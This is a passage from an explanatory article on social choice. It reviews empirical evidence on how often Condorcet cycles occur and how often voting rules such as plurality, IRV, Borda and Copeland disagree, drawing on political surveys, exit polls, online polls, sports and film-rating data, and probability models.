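None of the parliamentary elections has a cycle, and the only presidential election with one is Peru's in 2011. Barbaro and Kurella then tested whether chance could have created or hidden cycles. For each election, they drew 10,000 samples from the original respondents, with replacement, and looked for a cycle in each. They also made 10,000 copies of each election's data, moving every rating up or down by a random amount of up to 1.1 points.

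In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the resampled profiles contains a cycle. The highest rates are 18% for Peru in 2011 and 11% for Iceland in 2003, and Iceland's falls to 2% under the random changes to ratings. In the Peruvian presidential election, 26% of the resampled profiles have a cycle. But when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the survey responses to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from the original data and from all 10,000 resamples, and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the resamples. No cycle in the 253 elections therefore survived every test. However, such weights exist for only some of the surveys, and in Croatia in 2007 they raised the share of resamples with a cycle to 11.4%.

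The identity of the Condorcet winner is often much less certain. In the German survey from 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 respondents to 772. The Social Democrats are the Condorcet winner instead in about a quarter of the resamples, but none of the resamples has a cycle. The Dutch survey from 2017 has even narrower margins. The liberal party D66 beats the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beats GroenLinks, the green party, by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would produce a cycle. The only ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 third, and only 50 of the 938 respondents gave it.

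Other researchers have reported a few cycles. Barbaro and Kurella list two elections that probably had one, the 1994 Danish election and the 2016 American presidential election. They also cite a 2025 study by Zuheir Desai and Tasos Kalandrakis, who found that most of 196 parliamentary elections had no party that strictly beat every other. But those elections all had at least one party that lost to no other. The two studies therefore differ on how often one party strictly beats every other, not on whether there are cycles among the top parties.

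Rules can disagree even when there are no cycles. Barbaro and Kurella also applied Borda to their profiles, and 93.4% of the Borda winners are Condorcet winners. Borda picks a different winner in the other 6.6% (about 17 elections), a somewhat higher rate than the 4.4% in Calia and colleagues' political elections. Borda elects the same party 98% of the time when the Condorcet winner is social democratic or liberal, but 85% of the time when it is conservative or Christian democratic.

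Barbaro and Kurella also checked how often the Condorcet winner took office, and how often the Condorcet loser, which loses every head-to-head contest, entered government:

| | Parliament, plurality | Parliament, proportional | Parliament, mixed | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 26 | 135 | 51 | 41 |
| Condorcet winner came first | 68% | 61% | 82% | 79% |
| Condorcet winner led the government | 88% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
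| Condorcet winner in government | 92% | 89% | 98% | – |
| Condorcet loser in government | 0% | 13% | 6% | 2% |

In the Netherlands in 2010, D66 was the Condorcet winner but only the sixth-largest party, with 7% of the vote. In Switzerland in 2011, the Swiss People's Party won the most votes but was the Condorcet loser. Vicente Fox won Mexico's 2000 presidential election, although he was the Condorcet loser according to the survey. The Condorcet winner came third.

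These percentages come from comparing a survey with a real result, not from applying two rules to the same ballots. Electoral districts, tactical voting and coalition talks also affected who governed. Barbaro and Kurella compare the percentages with Borda's 93.4% and conclude that Borda elects the Condorcet winner more often than plurality does. Calia and colleagues' recounts support that conclusion, but the comparison exaggerates the gap because the Borda winners were calculated from the survey rankings, while the plurality results depended on the votes people actually cast.

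Lachat and Laslier (2024), in *Alternatives to plurality rule for single-winner elections*, used data from the same project to simulate elections under different rules. The alternatives to plurality they discuss include two-round voting, IRV, approval voting, score voting and majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. They also looked for features of a country's politics associated with disagreement between rules, such as ideological polarization, party-system fragmentation and affective polarization (hostility between supporters of different parties). Like Barbaro and Kurella, they found almost no cycles between parties.

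### The Styrian exit polls

In all these surveys, analysts had to derive rankings from scores. Darmann and Klamler (2023), in *Does the rule matter?*, asked voters for rankings, approvals and scores separately. On 24 November 2019, the day of a regional election in the Austrian state of Styria, their team approached voters leaving nine polling stations in the city of Graz. The 937 participants said how they had voted, ranked the six parties and marked those they approved of. They also rated each party twice, first as acceptable, neutral or unacceptable and then from −20 to 20.

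Supporters of some parties were much readier to answer than others. Green voters made up 36% of the sample but only 22% of the official vote at those polling stations, while voters for the right-wing Freedom Party made up 6% of the sample and 15% of the vote. Darmann and Klamler weighted the answers to correct for this, so each Freedom Party voter counts about two and a half times. They then applied nine rules:

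| Rule | Result, first to last |
|---|---|
| Plurality, plurality runoff, IRV | Greens, People's Party, Social Democrats, Freedom Party, Communists, NEOS |
| Borda | Greens, People's Party, Social Democrats, NEOS, Communists, Freedom Party |
| Head-to-head majorities | Greens, NEOS, Social Democrats, People's Party, Communists, Freedom Party |
| Approval | Greens, NEOS, Communists, People's Party, Social Democrats, Freedom Party |
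| Three-point scores | Greens, NEOS, People's Party, Social Democrats, Communists, Freedom Party |
| Scores from −20 to 20 | Greens, NEOS, Communists, Social Democrats, People's Party, Freedom Party |
| Anti-plurality | People's Party, Social Democrats, NEOS, Greens, Communists, Freedom Party |

The Greens win under eight of the nine rules, all except anti-plurality, which elects the party with the fewest last places. After weighting, two-thirds of voters put the Freedom Party last. Darmann and Klamler point out that this protects the center-right People's Party from last places, because voters who dislike both parties tend to dislike the Freedom Party more.

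The other places change a great deal from rule to rule. NEOS, a centrist liberal party, comes last under plurality and second under four other rules, because few voters put it first but many find it acceptable. The Freedom Party has more first places than NEOS but loses every head-to-head contest by a wide margin. Plurality and score voting elect the same party from these voters, but their rankings are otherwise almost unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of only 0.03 between plurality and the scores from −20 to 20. The correlation between the plurality and head-to-head rankings is 0.31.

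Some of the changes in the middle of the ranking depend on very small margins. NEOS takes second place in the head-to-head ranking because it beats the Social Democrats by 50.5% to 49.5%, in a sample with 873 complete rankings. The evidence for the Freedom Party's fall is much stronger, since every rival beats it with at least 73% of the weighted vote.

The survey also shows that counting first preferences on ranked ballots as plurality votes can give the wrong winner. In the official count at the nine polling stations, the People's Party beat the Greens by 23.9% to 21.7%. In the weighted first preferences, the Greens led by 27.6% to 25.8%. Darmann and Klamler attribute the difference to a substantial number of people voting tactically for a party other than their favorite, which a count of first preferences would miss.

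An earlier survey by Darmann, Klamler and colleagues, from the 2015 Styrian election, also produced a steady winner. Of the eight parties that ran, the Social Democrats came first and the People's Party second very consistently across the rules. Song describes another study of that election, based on an online survey from two weeks before the vote. The researchers found no cycle in the responses themselves but 13 cycles in 1,000 resampled profiles.

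### Elections inside societies

Elections in professional societies and trade unions often have several candidates and unusual ballots. The American Psychological Association (APA) elects its president by IRV, typically with five candidates and more than 15,000 voters. In *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (2007), Michel Regenwetter and colleagues compared plurality, IRV, Borda and the Condorcet rules on four of these elections.

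Many APA members rank only some of the candidates, so the researchers did the calculations twice, once assuming that each voter has a strict preference between every two candidates, even where the ballot doesn't show it, and once allowing voters to be indifferent. According to Song, they found no cycle under either assumption, in the original data or in 8,000 resampled profiles. In 2014 Regenwetter and two other colleagues extended the work to 12 APA elections with 3,000 resamples each, and fewer than 0.3% of the resamples contained a cycle.

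Resampling an election thousands of times can show that its result is stable, but it doesn't add independent elections to the sample. If plurality missed the Condorcet winner in 9.3% of APA elections, the rate in Song's German surveys, it would still have no misses in four independent elections about 68% of the time, and none in 12 about 31% of the time. Perfect agreement in a handful of APA elections is therefore compatible with the German figure.

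Approval ballots require a bolder inference about voters' rankings. Suppose 40 voters approve only A and 60 approve both B and C. B and C each beat A by 60 to 40, but nobody has said whether they prefer B or C, so we can't tell which of the two is the Condorcet winner. Regenwetter and Bernard Grofman faced this problem in 1998, when they studied approval voting, Borda and Condorcet winners in seven elections held under approval voting. To infer rankings from approvals, a researcher has to assume something about how voters with a given ranking decide where to stop approving. Any agreement between approval and the other rules then depends partly on that assumption.

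In the Styrian exit poll, Darmann and Klamler found that 87% of voters never ranked a party they disapproved of above one they approved of, and 94% approved of the party they ranked first. Approvals therefore fit rankings fairly well. But voters approved of 2.12 parties on average, and their approvals don't show which of those parties they preferred. Scores are also an imperfect substitute for rankings, since only 63% of voters gave scores (from −20 to 20) that were consistent with their own rankings.

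In *An empirical evaluation of six voting procedures*, Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport (1993) compared two versions of plurality, approval, Borda, IRV with a repeated variant, and the single transferable vote. They used data from 37 elections held by British trade unions, professional associations and non-profit organizations, and judged the procedures by criteria from voting theory.

### Why researchers reach different conclusions

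Regenwetter and his colleagues stress how well the rules agree, while Darmann and Klamler conclude that the choice of rule matters. Much of this conflict comes from comparing different outputs. Darmann and Klamler found a consistent winner, which they say fits Regenwetter's work. Their case rests mainly on the lower places, which matter in Styria because it elects its parliament by proportional representation and the parties in third and fourth place win seats too. They draw the same contrast with McCune and McCune, who studied single-winner American elections.

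The choice of rules to compare explains much of the remaining variation in disagreement rates. In Song's surveys, minimax and STAR choose different winners in at most 3% of profiles, as do IRV and the Condorcet rules. Plurality and approval disagree most often, in almost one profile in four. The rules in the low-disagreement pairs all take account of majority preferences between the leading candidates, which plurality and approval do not.

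Researchers can also mean that the rules perform about equally well. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, tested 54 rules on simulated three-candidate elections, some of them generated from Politbarometer scores. They measured how often each rule elects the candidate with the highest total utility, meaning the sum of the benefits to all voters. Most of the rules had very similar success rates, and plurality was among the few that performed poorly. But, as with Condorcet efficiency, similar success rates don't show that two rules elect the same winners.

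Tideman argues that even a 2.54% rate is cause for concern. When IRV and a Condorcet rule disagree, he expects the Condorcet winner to be a centrist and the IRV winner to be far from the center, so the few disagreements would tend to be large. Burlington's 2009 election, in which IRV elected a Progressive instead of the Democrat Andy Montroll, fits that description. The count of 26 surveys shows only how often the two winners differed, not how far apart they were, so it is not evidence for his expectation.

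## How often do they disagree in polls and rankings outside politics?

The elections and surveys described so far mostly have hundreds or thousands of voters and fewer than a dozen alternatives. Many group decisions are much smaller, and some rankings have no human voters, such as a league table of cities that combines a dozen statistics. The voting rules generally agree less often in these settings, but their rates of agreement vary far more. Every pair of rules elects the same winner at least 98% of the time in a set of rankings of mixed-martial-arts fighters, while plurality and Borda elect different winners 76% of the time in a set of city rankings.

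### Online polls

The Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) is a free website where anyone can run a poll with ranked ballots. Todd and Volić, who also looked for Condorcet winners in American, Scottish and Australian elections, found one in 73.62% of 22,309 CIVS polls. The other 5,884 polls, about one in four, had none, compared with one Scottish election in 76.

CIVS polls have far fewer voters and more options than public elections. Those with a Condorcet winner average 33 ballots and 9 options. A typical poll may well have fewer than 33 ballots, since a few big polls can raise the average. According to CIVS's *Conditions of data release* (2024), the data include polls with as few as three voters.

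In polls this small, a tie can leave no Condorcet winner even without a cycle. Suppose two of four voters put A first and the other two put B first. A and B tie head to head, and no third option can beat either of them, so the poll has no Condorcet winner however the voters rank the other options. Voters can also mark "no opinion" on an option, so ties can happen with an odd number of voters. Todd and Volić don't separate ties from cycles, so the share of polls with a cycle among the leading options is at most 26%, and probably much lower.

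The number of voters seems to matter a lot. Andrew Myers, who runs CIVS, studied its non-political polls in 2024. He found a Condorcet winner in 83% of the polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. The second figure is almost the same as the Scottish one. Large polls may differ from small ones in other ways, such as subject or number of options, but more ballots should produce some increase on their own because they make exact ties rarer.

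To protect privacy, CIVS deletes around 10% of ballots at random. This matters more in small polls, where it can turn a 3–2 majority into a tie. The release also contains test polls, often with made-up ballots. CIVS flags them, but Todd and Volić left out only 168 of the 22,477 polls in the release, so some test polls may remain in their figure. CIVS also removes poll titles and option names, so nobody can check whether the rate depends on the topic.

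Two Condorcet rules can therefore disagree in at most 26% of the polls. How often plurality, IRV or Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner in the other 74% is unknown, because Todd and Volić used the polls to test a different rule, BallotRank, which elected the Condorcet winner every time there was one.

### Baseball awards

Voting rules can agree even when the electorate is small. The Baseball Writers' Association of America chooses the winners of eight awards with ranked ballots and a modified Borda count. On a Most Valuable Player ballot, first place is worth 14 points, second place 9, third place 8, and so on down to 1 point for tenth. The extra points for first place make the rule somewhat closer to plurality.

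Calia and colleagues recounted 77 sets of award ballots. Plurality, IRV, Borda, Baldwin, the Condorcet criterion and the official scoring all picked the same player in 72 of them, or 93.5%. In two of the other five, the only difference was that plurality produced a tie for first. Two of the 77 sets had no Condorcet winner. The rules agreed more often on these awards than in the political elections Calia and colleagues studied (88.1%).

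One of these awards, the 2016 Cy Young Award for the best pitcher in the American League, had 30 voters, close to the CIVS average. So the number of voters can't fully explain the missing Condorcet winners on CIVS. Calia and colleagues think the writers agree mainly because the voters' names are published, which puts pressure on each writer to back a favorite once one emerges. If they are right, the ballots understate how much the writers disagree.

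The 2016 award is also one of the exceptions. Justin Verlander had 14 first-place votes, Rick Porcello had 8, and other pitchers had the remaining 8, so plurality elects Verlander. But all 16 writers who didn't put Verlander first ranked Porcello above him, so Porcello beats him 16 to 14. Porcello is the Condorcet winner and also wins under IRV, Borda, Baldwin and the official scoring. Two writers left Verlander off their five-place ballots. Calia and colleagues wonder whether some writers did this to help Porcello, but they found no evidence for it.

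### Film ratings on Netflix

Researchers can use film ratings to study profiles with hundreds of voters and very few alternatives. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, used the data that Netflix released for a public competition, the Netflix Prize. The data contain about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5, that 480,189 users gave to 17,770 films between 2002 and 2005.

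Mattei and colleagues built elections by taking three films and finding users who had given each a different rating. A user who rated them 5, 3 and 1, for example, supplied a ballot ranking them in that order. The three films counted as an election if at least 350 users supplied ballots. There are nearly a trillion possible sets of three films, so they split the films at random into ten groups of 1,777 and searched only within each group. This produced 14,003,522 three-film elections, typically with about 600 ballots and at most 24,670. They produced another 11,362,358 elections by adding a fourth film where enough users had given all four different ratings.

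Cycles were extremely rare. About one in 2,100 of the four-film elections (5,402 in total) had a cycle through all four films. The rate stayed below 0.4% in each of the ten groups even when cycles among just three of the films were included.

Single-peaked preferences, a classic explanation for the absence of cycles, can't explain why cycles are rare here. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed along a line, such as left to right, so that each voter likes an alternative less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Majorities can't form a cycle when this holds, but it held in fewer than 0.05% of the three-film elections. Mattei and colleagues suspect that cycles are rare because most people agree that certain films are better than others, and give the example of *The Godfather* against *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*.

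Condorcet efficiency averaged about 95% for plurality, Borda and a repeated version of IRV. The repeated version produces a full ranking by finding the IRV winner, removing it and running IRV again on the remaining films. Its top film is always the ordinary IRV winner, so IRV did somewhat worse on films than in public elections, where its efficiency is above 98%. Efficiency was lowest, at about 88%, for 2-approval on three films. This rule gives one point to each of a voter's top two, so with three films it is the same as anti-plurality, which differed from the other rules in the Styrian exit poll.

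Mattei and colleagues also compared each rule's full ranking with Copeland's:

| Rule | Three films | Four films |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, repeated IRV | 98% | 98% |
| Plurality | 92% | 87% |
| 2-approval | 90% | 96% |

The paper describes these figures as how often the rules agree, but they are Spearman correlations, so 98% probably means an average correlation of 0.98. Plurality gets worse when a fourth film is added, even though its winner may not change, because it ranks the other films only by first-place votes.

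Agreement this high depends partly on how Mattei and colleagues chose the elections. Requiring three or four different ratings excludes users who thought two of the films about equally good, as well as sets of films that few people could tell apart. They acknowledge that this could inflate the share of elections with a Condorcet winner. The 25 million elections are also far from independent, because the same users and films appear in many of them.

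### The PrefLib library

Most research on ranking data outside politics relies on PrefLib, a public library of preference data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. It contains ballots from real elections, including the Burlington ballots that Calia and colleagues used, and people's rankings of things like films and types of sushi. Before 2023 it held 701 profiles in 36 datasets. Many of these profiles had few alternatives or many ties. According to Boehmer and Schaar, only 165, from eight sources, had at least ten alternatives and not too many ties.

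Boehmer and Schaar assembled their own collection to fill that gap, and it is now part of PrefLib too. It has much longer lists of alternatives, with almost no ties. Most of the older PrefLib profiles record what people said they preferred, whereas the ballots in this collection are races, weeks, countries or statistical indicators. For example, a Formula 1 season becomes an election in which the drivers are the candidates and each race is a ballot that ranks them by finishing time. The collection therefore shows how voting rules behave on rankings in general, and its disagreement rates shouldn't be read as rates for human preferences.

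### Races, weeks and indicators as voters

Boehmer and Schaar analyzed twelve of their datasets. They first removed alternatives and ballots until every remaining ballot ranked every remaining alternative. Then they created 500 profiles per dataset, each time picking one of these complete elections at random, choosing 15 of its alternatives at random, and drawing 30 ballots with replacement. The conference version of their paper, *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data* (2023), gives the results for each dataset. The last three columns here show how often each rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one:

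| Dataset | One ballot per | Has a Condorcet winner | Plurality | Borda | IRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martial-arts fighters | Week | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Spotify songs, one country over a month | Day | 98% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| College football, one week | Media outlet | 97% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| College football, one outlet over a season | Week | 96% | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Tennis players | Week | 96% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
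| Universities | Criterion | 95% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Spotify songs, one day worldwide | Country | 92% | 89% | 80% | 96% |
| Formula 1, one race | Lap | 84% | 90% | 77% | 97% |
| Formula 1, one season | Race | 80% | 91% | 77% | 97% |
| Countries | Happiness indicator | 78% | 83% | 86% | 93% |
| Tour de France | Stage | 75% | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Cities | Quality-of-life indicator | 37% | 46% | 84% | 60% |
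| All twelve | – | 86% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

The overall figures weight every dataset equally, so they depend heavily on which datasets are in the collection. The city profiles all come from one table of 216 cities and 12 indicators, yet they make up a twelfth of the total. Without them, the share of profiles with a Condorcet winner rises from 86% to 90%.

The five datasets at the top have very similar ballots as well as high agreement. In the average martial-arts profile, all 30 ballots put 89% of the pairs of fighters in the same order. The similarity is partly because a fighter's or tennis player's ranking each week depends heavily on the previous week's. Tennis players, for example, keep the points from a tournament for roughly a year. Thirty weekly rankings are therefore much less independent than ballots from thirty people.

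By contrast, almost no pair of cities comes out in the same order on every indicator, and some indicators conflict directly. Big cities, for instance, tend to have good access to healthcare but a lot of pollution. The 30 ballots in each profile come from only 12 indicators, so by chance some indicators get several times the weight of others. Ties account for part of the low rate of Condorcet winners. Another 28% of city profiles have only a weak Condorcet winner, which ties with at least one rival, and the remaining 35% have neither kind.

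Boehmer and Schaar used the same daily Spotify charts to build elections with two kinds of voters. Borda elects the Condorcet winner 96% of the time when the voters are the days of one month in one country, but only 80% of the time when they are different countries on the same day. Listeners in one country play much the same songs from day to day, while tastes differ between countries.

Borda does especially badly on Formula 1, where even plurality elects the Condorcet winner more often. Boehmer and Schaar don't explain this. A plausible reason, at least for single races, is that the fastest driver ranks almost last on a lap with a pit stop, and so loses up to 14 Borda points but only one first place.

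Turned into disagreement, the rates for each pair of rules are:

| Pair | All twelve datasets | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality runoff and IRV | 4–6% | 28% |
| Copeland and IRV | 12% | 61% |
| Copeland and plurality runoff | 13% | 62% |
| Plurality and plurality runoff | 13% | 45% |
| Plurality and IRV | 14% | 50% |
| Borda and Copeland | 16% | 31% |
| Plurality and Copeland | 18% | 70% |
| Borda and IRV | 22% | 68% |
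| Borda and plurality runoff | 23% | 68% |
| Plurality and Borda | 26% | 76% |

The first row has a range because Boehmer and Schaar give 96% agreement in their text and 94% in their chart. Nearly all the overall disagreement rates are well above those from public elections. Plurality and IRV disagree twice as often as in the political elections that Calia and colleagues studied, and Borda and IRV more than four times as often. But in the martial-arts profiles, Boehmer and Schaar found that Borda differed from each of the other rules 2% of the time and that the other rules almost never differed from each other.

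Much of the disagreement comes from profiles without a Condorcet winner, where every pair of rules except plurality runoff and IRV agrees 27 to 48 percentage points less often. Tie-breaking somewhat exaggerates this disagreement, since ties are common in these profiles (Copeland, for example, returns one in 37% of them). Boehmer and Schaar found higher agreement when they counted two rules as agreeing if their sets of tied winners overlapped.

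The college football rankings for a single week are probably the closest thing in the collection to a panel of human judges, because each ballot is one media outlet's assessment of the same teams. The rules almost always elect the Condorcet winner in these rankings. But the outlets judge teams on the same games, and there may be something like a right answer. City rankings are a better guide to what happens when the ballots measure different things. Rankings of language models that combine several benchmarks have the same structure, since each benchmark counts as one voter.

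### Full rankings

Only Kemeny, Borda and Copeland produce full rankings whose Spearman correlations with each other average above 0.5 across the twelve datasets. Every pair that includes plurality, plurality runoff or IRV averages below 0.5, even though IRV and Copeland elect the same winner 88% of the time.

On average, only about four of the 15 alternatives in a profile get any first places, so under plurality the tie-breaking rule decides the order of the other eleven. This explains why plurality's ranking correlates very little with those of the other rules in the martial-arts profiles, even though it almost always elects the same fighter. The other rules' rankings all correlate with one another at 0.63 or higher in these profiles, and Copeland and Kemeny reach 0.98.

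In the city profiles, most pairs of rules produce uncorrelated rankings. The rankings from Kemeny, Borda and Copeland are weakly correlated with each other, as are those from plurality and IRV. When someone ranks cities using these indicators, the choice of rule therefore determines much of the order.

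## Why do the rules usually agree, and when do they part?

In every collection described so far except the city rankings, most profiles have a Condorcet winner, and the usual rules elect it more often than not. If voters ranked the alternatives at random, Condorcet winners would be far rarer and the rules would disagree much more often, so the agreement must come from some pattern in real preferences.

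### What random ballots would produce

Under impartial culture, each voter in effect picks a ranking by rolling a die. With three alternatives there are six possible rankings. Consider A's contests against B and C. A comes first in two of the six rankings, so it wins both comparisons there. It comes last in another two and loses both. In the remaining two it is in the middle, where it wins one and loses one. The two comparisons therefore go the same way in four rankings and opposite ways in two, so their correlation is 4/6 − 2/6 = 1/3. With many voters, A's two margins of victory approximately follow a joint normal distribution with that correlation, and the chance that A wins both contests is

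$$\frac{1}{4}+\frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi}\approx 0.304.$$

B and C each have the same chance, and there can't be two Condorcet winners. So there is a Condorcet winner 91.2% of the time and a cycle the other 8.8%. The same method gives higher figures for more alternatives:

| Alternatives | Profiles without a Condorcet winner under impartial culture |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% |
| 10 | 49% |
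| 15 | 61% |

Only one of the 1,022 German surveys that Song studied lacks a Condorcet winner, although about 500 should, since the surveys list 10.6 politicians on average. Boehmer and Schaar's profiles have 15 alternatives and 30 ballots each, and only 14% of the profiles lack a Condorcet winner, even though ties can easily occur with so few ballots.

The rules would also disagree more often if ballots were random. With three candidates, plurality and IRV differ when the second-placed candidate overtakes the leader after IRV removes the third. McCune and Wilson calculate a 4.08% chance that the candidates' first-place totals fall in one particular order and the second then overtakes the first. There are six possible orders, so the two rules would differ in about 24.5% of elections. They differed in 6.9% of the political elections that Calia and colleagues recounted. In *Disagreement of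 Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, an unfinished 2023 draft, Calia and Sivek simulated random ballots for five candidates, and the two rules differed 45% of the time.

The main reason is that random ballots make every contest extremely close. A typical margin between two candidates is about the square root of the number of voters, or roughly 300 votes out of 100,000. In Alaska's August 2022 election, Begich beat Peltola head to head by 8,430 votes out of about 167,000, some 20 times the margin expected under impartial culture. Even a slight shared preference makes margins much larger than random ballots would. If each of 100,000 voters has a 51% chance of preferring A to B, A's expected lead is 2,000 votes, and chance will almost never reverse it. With that many voters, a cycle is likely only if the underlying preferences already form one.

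The 8.8% figure was never a good forecast for real elections. In *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?*, Plassmann and Tideman (2013) quote the voting theorist William Gehrlein's remark that no study using the standard models had suggested that those models reflect reality. McCune and Wilson treat impartial culture as a worst case, in which odd results are relatively likely.

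### Why there is usually a Condorcet winner

In many elections the rules agree because one candidate has a majority of first places, and so wins under plurality, both runoff rules and every Condorcet rule. Graham-Squire and McCune estimate that at least 100 American elections had such a majority. Under impartial culture with many voters, these majorities almost never occur.

A majority favorite can still lose under Borda, as in the majority profile. Suppose a share s of the voters put A first, out of m alternatives. A averages at least s(m − 1) points per voter. A rival averages at most s(m − 2) + (1 − s)(m − 1), by coming second on every ballot that puts A first and first on all the others. A is therefore certain to win if s exceeds (m − 1)/m, which is two-thirds with three alternatives but 93% with fifteen. In practice, with three alternatives, Plassmann and Tideman estimate that a majority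 favorite loses under Borda at most once in 2,500 elections with 1,000 or more voters, but about twice in 100 elections with 11 voters.

When no alternative is the first choice of a majority, a Condorcet winner may still exist because preferences are single-peaked. This means the alternatives can be placed on a shared line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with such preferences always have a Condorcet winner. If the voters are ordered from left to right by their favorites, the winner is the middle voter's favorite, M. For any alternative X to the left of M, every voter whose favorite is M or further right prefers M to X, because M is either their favorite or between X and their favorite. These voters are a majority, since they include the middle voter and everyone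 to the right. The same argument works for alternatives to the right of M, so M beats them all.

But Black's theorem doesn't imply that other rules will elect M. The compromise profile is single-peaked, with C between A and B, yet plurality, IRV and the Condorcet rules elect three different candidates. The majority profile is also single-peaked, with B in the middle, and Borda disagrees with all the other rules on it.

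The theorem also applies to very few real profiles. Only 1.3% of Boehmer and Schaar's profiles are single-peaked, and nearly all of those are rankings of martial-arts fighters. About half of the profiles become single-peaked only after removing at least 23 of the 30 ballots. Boehmer and Schaar also cite a study of two large sets of ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, where this would require removing more than 95% of the voters.

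Most of these profiles have a Condorcet winner anyway, so single-peakedness can't be the usual reason. Approximate single-peakedness may still help. If M beats X by 55% to 45% when everyone's preferences fit the line, M still beats X after 4% of the voters switch to any other ranking. A weaker condition, value restriction, also rules out cycles when the number of voters is odd. It requires that any three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle one of the three last. Boehmer and Schaar found that value-restricted profiles are quite common.

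Tideman gives a more general argument, based on a spatial model. Each candidate has a position in a space of two or more dimensions, such as economic and social policy, and voters rank the candidates by how close they are. For any two candidates X and Y, the voters closer to X are all on one side of the boundary halfway between them, and those closer to Y are on the other. If the voters form a symmetrical cloud, the side that contains its center has more than half of them, so in every head-to-head contest the candidate nearer the center wins. If X is nearer the center than Y, and Y is nearer than Z, then X is nearer than Z, so the majorities can't form a cycle. Only random variation in who votes could produce one.

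Plassmann and Tideman found that a spatial model describes real three-candidate rankings far better than the other models they tested, twelve in all. They use it only to generate realistic ballots, and say they aren't defending it as a model of how voters behave. The good fit therefore supports Tideman's conclusion that cycles should be rare more than it supports his explanation of why. Real electorates needn't be symmetrical, and the model hardly applies to Boehmer and Schaar's data, where the "voters" are races, weeks or statistics.

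In those data, a simpler reason is that the ballots agree on which alternatives are good. On average, two ballots from the same profile share about 6.1 of their top eight alternatives, compared with 4.3 if the rankings were random. They agree about as much on the bottom eight, but less on the middle. This agreement leaves only some head-to-head contests in doubt.

The city rankings are closer to a pattern that Boehmer and Schaar call antagonism, in which half of the ballots rank the alternatives in one order and the other half in the reverse order. In a perfectly antagonistic profile, every pair of alternatives ties. This helps explain why so many of the city profiles have only a weak Condorcet winner or none.

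### Most disagreements happen despite a Condorcet winner

Boehmer and Schaar conclude that the rules often agree because most profiles have a Condorcet winner and the rules usually elect it. One might infer that most disagreements come from the profiles without one, but for most pairs of rules they don't. With q again as the share of profiles without a Condorcet winner, let D₀ be the disagreement rate of any two rules in those profiles and D₁ their rate in the others. Their overall rate is

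$$D = qD_0 + (1-q)D_1.$$

Borda and plurality disagree in 26% of Boehmer and Schaar's profiles, and q is 14%. A conference poster by Boehmer and Schaar gives the agreement between the two rules as 29% when there is no Condorcet winner, so D₀ is 71%. Then

$$D_1 = \frac{0.26 - 0.14 \times 0.71}{0.86} \approx 0.19.$$

Profiles without a Condorcet winner therefore contribute about 10 of the 26 percentage points, and those with one contribute the other 16, or 62% of the disagreement. The same calculation for other pairs gives:

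| Pair | Overall (D) | No Condorcet winner (D₀) | Condorcet winner (D₁) | Share of disagreements with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda and plurality | 26% | 71% | 19% | 62% |
| Borda and Copeland | 16% | 43% | 12% | 62% |
| Borda and IRV | 22% | 69% | 14% | 56% |
| Plurality and Copeland | 18% | 62% | 11% | 52% |
| Plurality and IRV | 14% | 50% | 8% | 50% |
| Copeland and IRV | 12% | 60% | 4% | 30% |

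The last two columns are approximate because the inputs are rounded and the results depend on how ties are treated. For example, IRV's Condorcet efficiency of 94% implies that D₁ for Copeland and IRV is 6%, not 4%. Still, each pair of rules is much more likely to disagree in a profile without a Condorcet winner, but Copeland and IRV are the only pair for which such profiles account for most of the disagreement.

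The share of disagreements that come from profiles without a Condorcet winner depends on q, the proportion of such profiles. In public elections, q is so small that cycles hardly matter. Calia and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in 0.4% of political elections, while plurality and Borda disagreed in 8.6%, so at least 95% of those disagreements occurred where there was a Condorcet winner. In the city profiles, q is 63%. When there is a Condorcet winner in these profiles, Borda picks it 84% of the time and plurality 46%, so their disagreement rate in such cases (D₁) must be between 38% and 70%. Since the two rules disagree in 76% of the city profiles overall, between two-thirds and four-fifths of their disagreements come from profiles without a Condorcet winner.

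### How each rule misses the Condorcet winner

With three candidates and no ties, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first-place votes. No rival can win outright in the first round, because a majority of first-place votes would mean beating the Condorcet winner head to head. If the Condorcet winner reaches the final round, it wins, because only two candidates remain.

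C must then have less than a third of the first places, but it can't have too few. Let a, b and c be the three candidates' shares of first places, and suppose everyone ranks all three. To beat A, C needs half of the votes, so the share of B's supporters who put C second must be more than

$$\frac{1/2-c}{b}.$$

If C has 28% of first places and its two rivals have 36% each, C needs second place from 61% of each rival's supporters to beat both rivals head to head. If C has only 10% and the others have 45% each, it needs 89%. IRV is therefore most likely to miss a head-to-head winner who is a fairly close third and a popular second choice. Both American cases fit this description. Begich had 28.5% of first places in Alaska, and Montroll had 28.9% in Burlington when three candidates remained.

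Plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner, C, whenever another candidate has more first places. With three candidates, this happens every time IRV fails to elect C, and sometimes when IRV does elect C. With four, IRV can fail to elect a Condorcet winner that plurality elects. Suppose C has 26 first places, A and B have 25 each, and D has 24. IRV removes D first. If D's ballots split evenly between A and B, C is then in last place and IRV removes it next. C is still the Condorcet winner if all of A's and B's supporters rank it second.

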